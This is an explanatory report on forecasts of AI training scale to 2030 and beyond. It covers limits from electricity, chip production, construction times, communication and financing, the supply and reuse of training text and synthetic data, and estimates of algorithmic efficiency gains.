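Forecasters do not all use the same one. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which estimates when transformative AI will arrive, projects investment in training runs. The best-known study of the physical limits, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, came out in 2024 and is also about single runs, but it estimates how large a run could be, not how much companies will invest. It took the largest runs of the time, about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and asked whether six more years of fourfold growth were feasible. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP probably would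 be by 2030. These are its estimates for each limit, apart from the supply of data:

| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data links between sites | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ |
| Delays within a cluster | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

### Electricity

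The 2024 study projected that electricity would run short first. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s, which needed 1,700 watts each including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in all. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. But the study also projected that chips would become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, that lower-precision arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or 6 GW.

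A single site might supply 1 to 5 GW. The study projected 90 GW of data-centre capacity across the United States in 2030, of which other uses would take 60 GW. If the best-supplied company could put 26% of the remaining 30 GW into one run spread across the country, that run would have about 8 GW.

Companies have since expanded faster than this suggests. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025, and it expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. According to Epoch AI, AI uses about equal amounts of power for training, experiments and answering users. If OpenAI reached 12 GW and used a third of it for training, that would be 4 GW. This is two-thirds of the power that the 2024 study estimated a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need, and OpenAI would have it more than two years ahead of the study's projection. A later forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research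 institute, puts the largest runs at 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

Electricity is also cheap compared with chips. Epoch AI estimated that a company building all its own power plants would add about 40% to its chip costs in 2030. Delays are harder to avoid by spending more, since new transmission lines take about ten years and the average wait to connect a power plant to the American grid had reached five years. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, which favours companies that generate power on site.

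### Chip production

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. The 2024 study estimated, in its middle case, that one company could have 100 million available for training by 2030, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It predicted that packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory would limit production. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that these were the bottlenecks in 2025.

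By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, including about 13 million that year. Epoch AI finds that the combined computing power of the chips sold each year is growing 2.5-fold annually, down from sixfold in 2023. If that rate continued, the total sold would reach about 870 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. A company that used 26% of them for nine months, at 40% of their peak speed, could train a model using 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

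This is enough for even the fivefold projection, but companies must also be able to afford the chips. Performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year for computing power to grow 2.5-fold. The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, are on course to invest $770 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At 1.7-fold annual growth, their investment would pass $3.5 trillion in 2029.

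### Construction times

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger projects also take longer to pay off. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about six months. Building a very large data centre takes two to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, so investors wait longer to see whether the last expansion was profitable before they pay for the next. On these assumptions, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

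This forecast is about a company's total compute. Epoch AI thought that individual training runs could keep growing fivefold annually for another year or two even if total compute grew more slowly, because companies could devote more of their chips to training. It also assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the growth in compute spending at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, so the predicted slowdown hasn't appeared yet.

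Construction times make the next two years easier to forecast. A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so construction of any that will be ready before 2029 is already under way or about to start. The largest today, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, enough for 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months at 40% of peak speed. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, enough for 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would need about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the time a nine-month run on Hyperion finished. To stay on that trend, Meta would have to use lower-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed, and probably link several sites.

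### Communication between chips

Chips at different sites can share a training run because each can process a different part of a batch, the text a model learns from between updates to its parameters. The sites must combine their results after each batch. Epoch AI considered data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, where the two signal trips needed for each batch would take 110 milliseconds. At that rate, a 300-day run could include 240 million batches. With 60 million tokens per batch, the model could train on about 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

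The amount of data to send is a tighter limit. If each site had only one of the best network switches of 2024, combining the results for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about 5 seconds per batch, which would limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But companies can install more switches and fibre, which cost little compared with the chips.

Inside a data centre, a model's layers must run one after another, which causes small delays. These add up in larger models, which have more layers and train on more batches. Larger batches help only up to a point, after which the model learns very little from the extra text in each batch. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, chips available at the time would spend longer moving data than calculating, and that delays would stop growth altogether near 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

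Training runs are now close to the first of these thresholds, beyond which they become less efficient but remain possible. The 2024 study assumed groups of eight closely connected chips and named larger groups as one way to reduce the delays. Nvidia now sells racks of 72. Communication is unlikely to be the first constraint to stop growth before 2030.

### Money

The cost of training is rising about 3.5-fold a year, which would make it 500 times higher in five years. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov estimates that a training system for 2028 would cost about $140 billion and could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three and a half months. On the same trend, the system for 2030 would cost $770 billion, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more useful by then.

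Nesov's figures imply that a system for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $250 billion in 2030, with performance per dollar improving 1.49-fold a year. A system for the 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP run in the fivefold projection would cost about $2 trillion. Training for nine months would cut these costs to roughly $100 billion and $770 billion. So a company that can raise a few hundred billion dollars could afford the run in Epoch AI's 2024 study, but probably not the one projected from today's growth rate.

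Much of the money is now borrowed. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial Stability*, 2026). The industry, including chip makers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government, and the Bank expects it to need still more in 2027.

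The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. It adds that AI investment may be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which would make the next data centres more expensive to finance. The Bank does not predict that lending will stop. Epoch AI notes that investment already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders and on what AI companies earn.

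### A forecast from 2018

People have predicted before that the money would run out. Ryan Carey's 2018 analysis for AI Impacts, a research group, took the growth rate from "AI and Compute" and asked how long anyone could pay for it. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, then the largest experiment, had cost about $10 million, and that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The time left was therefore

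years = log₁₀(most anyone would pay / $10 million) × 1.1 to 1.4

Carey set the maximum spending for private companies at $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, which meant growth could continue for roughly 3.7 to 4.6 years. For the American government, the maximum was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, which allowed five to six years. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four more, for a limit of about ten years.

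Carey was right that the trend couldn't last. If it had continued, the largest run in mid-2025 would have used about 5,000 times as much compute as Grok 4 did. But the trend ended long before spending reached the budget limits. GPT-3 came two years after Carey's analysis and used about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At Carey's prices, it would have cost about $20 million, a thousandth of the private limit.

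The measured trend was misleading. Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went to simulating games, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its own trend because including it makes growth look faster before its release and slower afterwards. Carey's limits on spending also look low now. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, though that figure covers the whole company, while Carey's limits were for one experiment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later predicted that growth in compute would slow and that researchers would turn to more specialised methods, but companies kept scaling general-purpose models instead.

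### After 2028

Supporters of continued growth can point to this record and to revenue. In 2024, Epoch AI suggested that a new model earning over $20 billion in its first year would convince investors to keep funding growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could do even a small part of their work would justify trillions of dollars of investment. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds it feasible for all the main trends to continue until then. It lists the most likely reasons for a departure from those trends as a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which could speed growth up.

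The case for a slowdown is that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the rest of the industry by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, which they can't do indefinitely. Their share was perhaps 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, a 20% share would reach 100% around the middle of 2029. Before then, they would have to slow down or persuade the industry to build faster. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is possible only if AI is already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

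If spending stayed flat, compute would still grow as chips improved. Nesov estimates this growth at 1.4-fold a year, so repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years. At Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49, it would take 19. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects about 1.56-fold growth, because chip production would keep expanding and chip makers would have to accept lower profits. Nesov replies that lower profits would help only once and save less than three years.

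This disagreement matters less before 2030 than after. If a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, 3.6-fold annual growth would lead to 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, while 1.49-fold annual growth would lead to 1.1 × 10²⁹, a sixfold difference. By 2035 the difference would be nearly 500-fold.

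## Is there enough data to use the compute?

A company that increases its training compute 100-fold needs about 10 times as much text to get the full benefit, because under the Chinchilla law the best way to use more compute is to enlarge the model and its training text together.

To find how much text a run needs, take the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. A run on D tokens then has D/20 parameters, and since training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens,

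C = 6 × (D/20) × D, which gives D = √(20C/6)

For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, D is 58 trillion tokens and the model has 2.9 trillion parameters. Developers have roughly reached this scale. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for training GPT-6 Astra. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the text needed will grow 2.2-fold (√5) a year. A run of 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in mid-2030 would need 2,300 trillion tokens.

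If a company has split its compute optimally between model size and training data and then can't find any more text, it can still enlarge the model, but the gains shrink as the model grows. The table is calculated from the Chinchilla formula with its published constants.

| Increase in compute | Cut in reducible loss if model and text both grow | Cut if only the model grows |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 30% | 25% |
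| 100× | 51% | 36% |
| 1,000× | 65% | 41% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 45% |

The first tenfold increase in compute helps almost as much without new text as with it. After that, the lack of new text holds the company back more and more, and even an infinitely large model would gain only as much as ordinary scaling would with about 50 times the compute.

### How much text exists

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, largely redone in 2024). It starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, it estimates that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It projects growth of at most 10% a year.

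Much of the web is not worth training on. Filtering experiments suggest that developers can train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model noticeably worse. But they can also train on the good text several times. Adjusting for both, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that a single training run would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Their median estimate was 2028, with a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

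The stock of text runs out sooner if developers overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text so that it takes less compute to run. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock to run out by 2027 with fivefold overtraining and by 2025 with 100-fold overtraining.

Their original paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, roughly half of them from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such sources, which made the stock five times larger, and that repeating text did little harm, which made it another two to five times larger. The effective stock depends on training methods as well as on how much people have written, so it is likely to change again.

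### What has happened since 2024

Training sets have kept growing at about the rate Epoch AI expected. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, Qwen 3 used 36 trillion in 2025 and Llama 4 Scout used 40 trillion the same year.

Models also need more text than the 20-to-1 ratio implies. Many are now sparse, using only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Nesov cites measurements showing that a model using one in 32 of its parameters needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a model that uses them all. Meta found that 40 tokens per parameter was best for Llama 3. Multiplying 40 by six gives 240 tokens per active parameter, and at that ratio a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 200 trillion tokens instead of 58 trillion.

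If pretraining runs now use 10²⁷ FLOP and grow fivefold a year, they will need 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2028 at the old ratio, or by mid-2027 at the new one. If they now use only 10²⁶ FLOP, the dates move to mid-2030 and late 2028, respectively. The original median of 2028 still looks reasonable.

The companies' loss curves show no sign of a data shortage so far, and the speed-up that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's curve is evidence against one. But OpenAI measures its loss on code, so a shortage of good prose might hardly affect the curve.

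Developers' purchases show signs of scarcity. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reported in July 2026 that AI companies were ordering used books in lots of 1,000 to a million, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. Some kinds of text are already scarce. Only 1.3% of web content is in Chinese, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also describes medical data, mathematical text and high-quality code as scarce. A total for the whole web doesn't show these shortages, which matter if AGI has to do well in nearly every occupation.

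### What repeated text is worth

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, to find out how quickly repetition loses its value. They replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number, D′:

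D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

- U is the number of unique tokens.
- R is the number of repeats after the first pass through the text.
- R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. It came out at about 15.

With R* at 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times. More passes can never raise this above 16 times. In one test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass on 178 billion tokens.

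Too many passes over the same text can harm a model, although in the formula an extra pass is useless at worst. The model starts to memorise the text, which is called overfitting, and its predictions on new text get worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting in some runs and left most of those runs out of their fit.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with just 200 million tokens of web text and models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With standard settings, making more passes over the data or using larger models eventually raised the loss, and the lowest loss was 3.75. They then increased the weight decay, a setting that makes memorising harder by shrinking the parameters slightly at every training step. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With stronger weight decay, the loss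 fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

Next they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. They estimated that the loss would fall to 3.17 with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

That number is an extrapolation to infinite compute. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters and was worth 3.75 times as much text. Training them took thousands of times the compute that the 20-to-1 ratio would assign to 200 million tokens. The gain held up in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but a frontier training set is about 25,000 times larger. If a fivefold gain in effective text holds at that scale, it would support 25 times the compute, or two more years of growth at the current rate.

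The Chinchilla law needs an extra term to describe overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

Repeated tokens count as much as new ones in the third term, but the fourth term adds a penalty. This penalty grows with the number of repeats, R, and with the number of parameters per unique token, N/U, because a larger model has more room to memorise. P measures how badly a given training method overfits. Strong weight decay cut P by about 70%, which helps explain why it worked so well for Kim and colleagues.

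This changes how a developer with limited text should use extra compute. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best choice under Muennighoff's law is 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data, while under the new law it is 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, the larger one did better, with a perplexity of 17.73 compared with 19.34. They traced the disagreement to the basic constants in Muennighoff's law, which his team had taken from someone else's training runs. The largest models they used to fit their own law had only 1 billion parameters, and they say they can't confirm that it holds at frontier scale.

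In both laws, the value of a repeated token comes from a fitted formula. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured it by comparing each run on repeated text with runs on new text. A token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

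Chai and Xiong also found a point where more compute stops helping. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted law gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes through the data, and any further compute makes the model worse. Reaching that point takes about 40 times the compute of one efficient pass through the same text. But they used the same training method throughout, and Kim and colleagues had already shown that better settings can remove this kind of rise in loss.

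It isn't clear how many passes a dataset of tens of trillions of tokens can support. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suspects that it supports fewer than a smaller dataset would, because it already contains the same ideas many times in different words. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan et al., 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from a simple mathematical model and some tests on language models. Repeating text unevenly is riskier. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, the damage is worst when a moderately large part of the training set appears many times.

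### Synthetic text

Language models can write far more than people do. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, which is comparable to all the high-quality text in the main public archive of the web.

Synthetic text is most useful where software can check it. A model can attempt a million geometry problems, and a program can keep only the correct solutions. The checking adds information that the model did not have. AlphaGeometry learned geometry entirely from synthetic data. Nobody has a comparable program for checking a eulogy or a legal opinion. A model that trains on its own unchecked writing learns its own mistakes, and several rounds of this lead to model collapse, in which its output becomes more uniform and less like human text.

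Keeping real text in the mixture can prevent collapse. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model predicted real text better than the first, matching the loss of 3.43 they had estimated for an infinitely large single model. The generated text can't have contained facts missing from the original, so the second model must have learned more from the same information. The gain is limited, because rewriting text can't teach a model about something its sources never mention.

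A developer can also train a model on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Microsoft AI (2026) rejected this for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, arguing that abilities acquired by imitation are harder to steer. Distillation can't help the company with the strongest model, since it has no stronger one to imitate.

Generating synthetic text also takes compute. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so using text from a model of the same size takes a third more compute than using text from the web. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the generated text, each token kept takes 26 FLOP per parameter, more than four times as much as a token from the web.

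### Images, video and private data

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images amount to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, counting an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens. Adding both to the text of the indexed web would make the total about four times as large. Because compute grows with the square of the data, this would support 18 times as much compute, which is less than two years of growth at the current rate. This calculation assumes that a second of video is as useful for training as 30 tokens of text, which nobody has shown.

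There is better evidence that code can replace prose. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in code could double the effective amount of training data, even when they tested the models only on ordinary language. Developers now include a lot of code in their training data, so most of them already have this benefit.

Private text is plentiful but hard to get. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms hold about 1,000 trillion tokens in total and messaging apps hold about as many, and that using all of this text would delay running out of data by about a year and a half. No company could use all of it, because rival firms own different parts and training on people's private messages would violate their privacy and probably the law. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes talk of a "data brick wall", and Ilya Sutskever's remark that the world has reached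 "peak data", because developers have drawn almost entirely on the public web. This is a fair objection to those phrases, but the obstacles to using private text remain.

Companies could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. It would be absurd to spend that much on general web text, but a few million pages by surgeons or tax lawyers might be well worth the cost.

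### A hard stop, a lower exponent or a higher price

Forecasters can represent a data shortage in three ways, and the choice greatly affects the forecast date of AGI. The first is a hard stop, in which pretraining gains end at the most compute the available text can support, perhaps 3 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If AGI needs a lower loss than that compute can reach, it has to come from something other than more pretraining. The evidence for a hard stop is weak, because the experiments in which the loss stopped falling used a fixed set of text and a fixed training method, and developers can change both.

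If the compute needed per token rises once, progress is delayed but then continues at the same pace. For example, if every token required four times as much compute, a company whose compute grows fivefold a year would reach each level of loss about ten months later than otherwise. This best describes mathematics and programming, where developers can generate and check as much new material as they can pay for.

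A lower exponent affects a long-range forecast more, because the delay keeps growing. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year but better filtering, repetition and synthetic text increase the effective supply of data only 1.5-fold a year. The Chinchilla formula then implies that the reducible loss will eventually fall by 11% a year instead of 22%, so halving it will take about six years instead of three. The 1.5 is illustrative, but a slowdown like this seems likely for general prose from around 2028. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) attributes a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency between 2019 and 2025 to better data.

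A data shortage would matter much less if compute growth slowed first. If spending levelled off and compute grew only 1.49-fold a year from better chips alone, a compute-optimal run would need just 22% more text each year. A forecaster who assumes that slowdown should not also subtract the full effect of a data shortage.

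## How much progress comes from better methods instead of more compute?

Better training data is one of several ways to get a more capable model from the same amount of compute. Researchers also improve the network's design, the way training adjusts the parameters, and the split of compute between parameters and text. They usually call all of this algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead, because much of it may come from data rather than algorithms.

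### How to measure an efficiency gain

Researchers measure the gain from a new method by comparing how much compute the old and new methods need to reach the same result, such as a particular loss or benchmark score. The gain is the old method's compute divided by the new method's. If the old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²⁴, the new method is four times as efficient. A run's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by this gain.

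The most reliable way to get these numbers is to train a series of models with each method and compare the two curves. This is too expensive at the scale of the largest models, so most estimates rely on models that companies trained for other reasons.

### Estimates from existing models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They took the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters, N, with an effective number that grows over time:

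N_eff = N × e^(g × years since the reference date)

They did the same for the number of tokens, using a separate growth rate. If newer models reach lower losses than their size and amount of training text would explain, the fitted growth rates are positive. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so adding the two rates gives the growth rate of effective compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7-fold a year.

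The trend, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, while training compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to scaling. They warned that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between models in their data.

The calculation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. But the companies with the most compute may also have the best methods, which would make the effects of compute and methods hard to separate. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower for this reason.

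Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduced this problem by estimating the effect of compute separately. They used the capability score that became the ECI, in its original units, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the method. Models in the same family share their data and training method, so they have the same b, and any difference in capability between them should come from compute. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. With k fixed, the researchers could calculate b for every model whose training compute they knew. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

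At this value of k, fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, units of capability a year. Better methods add 0.30, so on these figures compute and methods contributed about equally. The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 units a year that the researchers measured at the frontier.

The sixfold estimate is fragile because k comes from only three families of four models each, and a small change in k changes the estimate a lot. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold yearly gain, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. The full uncertainty range is from no gain to 50-fold.

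In February 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates and gave a best guess that methods become ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. This includes post-training, which most earlier estimates hardly capture. The review also gives a reason to doubt such a high number. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly gain would make its methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two networks are not that different in design.

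Distillation may explain some of the discrepancy. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with only 3% of the training compute. But distillation requires training the larger model first, and estimates that leave out that compute overstate the method's efficiency.

### Better data or better models?

Patel and Han ran new experiments to separate the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public dataset, then trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a fully open model. The 2019 dataset contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset draws on the whole web, and its creators trained a classifier to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

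Patel and Han compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are not comparable between models trained on such different text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other, and adding their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

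Multiplying the two gains gives about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, far below the sixfold estimate. One reason may be that Patel and Han tested only public pretraining methods. Their largest runs also used only about an eighth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-1 in 2018.

The split between data and recipes may be different in larger runs too. A small model can store little of what it learns, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text. A large model can also learn from lower-quality text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model has to train on it many times. Patel and Han also point out that many changes to network design matter mainly because they stop large training runs from failing. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't measure that benefit.

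Magic, a company developing models for programming and AI research, reports much bigger gains. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) says that its methods are more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight base models. By its own measurements, Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for about $0.5 million. It attributes the gains to dozens of changes to the network, the training method and the data, and has not separated the data's contribution from the rest.

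Magic tested the models on text it had kept out of its training data, including private code and recent research papers. The gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 48-fold on code and 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. On research papers, it ranged from 21-fold in mathematics to 120-fold in computer science. Magic chose data to favour programming and AI research over subjects such as local news, so the gain for general ability is probably smaller than its best results suggest.

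The comparison may also overstate Magic's advantage if DeepSeek overtrained its model to make it cheaper to run. Part of the 50-fold difference would then come from that choice rather than from a worse method.

### Gains that grow with scale

A single number can describe an efficiency gain only if the new method helps small and large runs equally. Many methods help large runs more, and researchers call these gains scale-dependent. They arise when the new method has a steeper scaling law. Suppose the reducible loss at compute C is p/C^a with the old method and q/C^b with the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute that the old method would need gives

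efficiency gain = (p/q)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If a is 0.10 and b is 0.13, the gain is proportional to C^0.3, so it doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

Suppose a company discovers a method like this when its largest training run uses 10²³ FLOP, a scale at which the method makes no difference. The company adopts it anyway, finds no other new methods, and increases its training compute tenfold every year.

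| Years since the discovery | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute the old method would need (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²³ | 10²³ | 1× |
| 1 | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2× |
| 2 | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4× |
| 3 | 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 8× |

Someone who compared each year's model with the old method would conclude that efficiency was doubling every year, although nobody had discovered anything new since the start. If the company had stopped increasing compute after the first year, the gain would have stayed twofold. The eightfold gain required both the discovery and a thousandfold increase in compute, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

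Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect by training small models with old and new methods. Most individual changes, such as a different way of representing each token's position in the text, improved efficiency less than twofold. The gains overlapped, so the changes together improved efficiency 7.9-fold, rather than the 21.7-fold obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

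The biggest difference was between transformers, the kind of network in nearly all current language models, and LSTMs, an older kind that processes text one token at a time. The transformer was about eight times as efficient at reaching a fairly high loss, but 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one that took more compute. Extending both curves to a typical training run of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gives these gains:

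- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7-fold from dividing compute between parameters and text as Chinchilla did instead of as Kaplan's team advised
- 2.6-fold from everything else, including sparse networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token

The gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. This would explain why estimates based on large models are much higher than the gains in small experiments. But the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

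Gundlach and colleagues also show that the rate of progress depends on the baseline. In their extrapolation, sparse transformers become 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs. The same sparse transformers are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

The second comparison is more useful for forecasting, because leading developers replaced LSTMs years ago and can't do it again. GPT-1 was already a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the post-2017 transformer improvements they tested helped about equally at every scale they tried. The sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 must therefore come mostly from other sources, such as better data, post-training or methods that companies have kept secret. Some of those may also depend on scale, but Gundlach and colleagues didn't test them.

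A separate study of existing models was inconclusive. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tests whether extra compute raised scores on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, more in later years than around 2023. The estimated effect was larger in every later period, as expected if newer methods worked better at scale. But none of the increases was statistically significant, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial increase.

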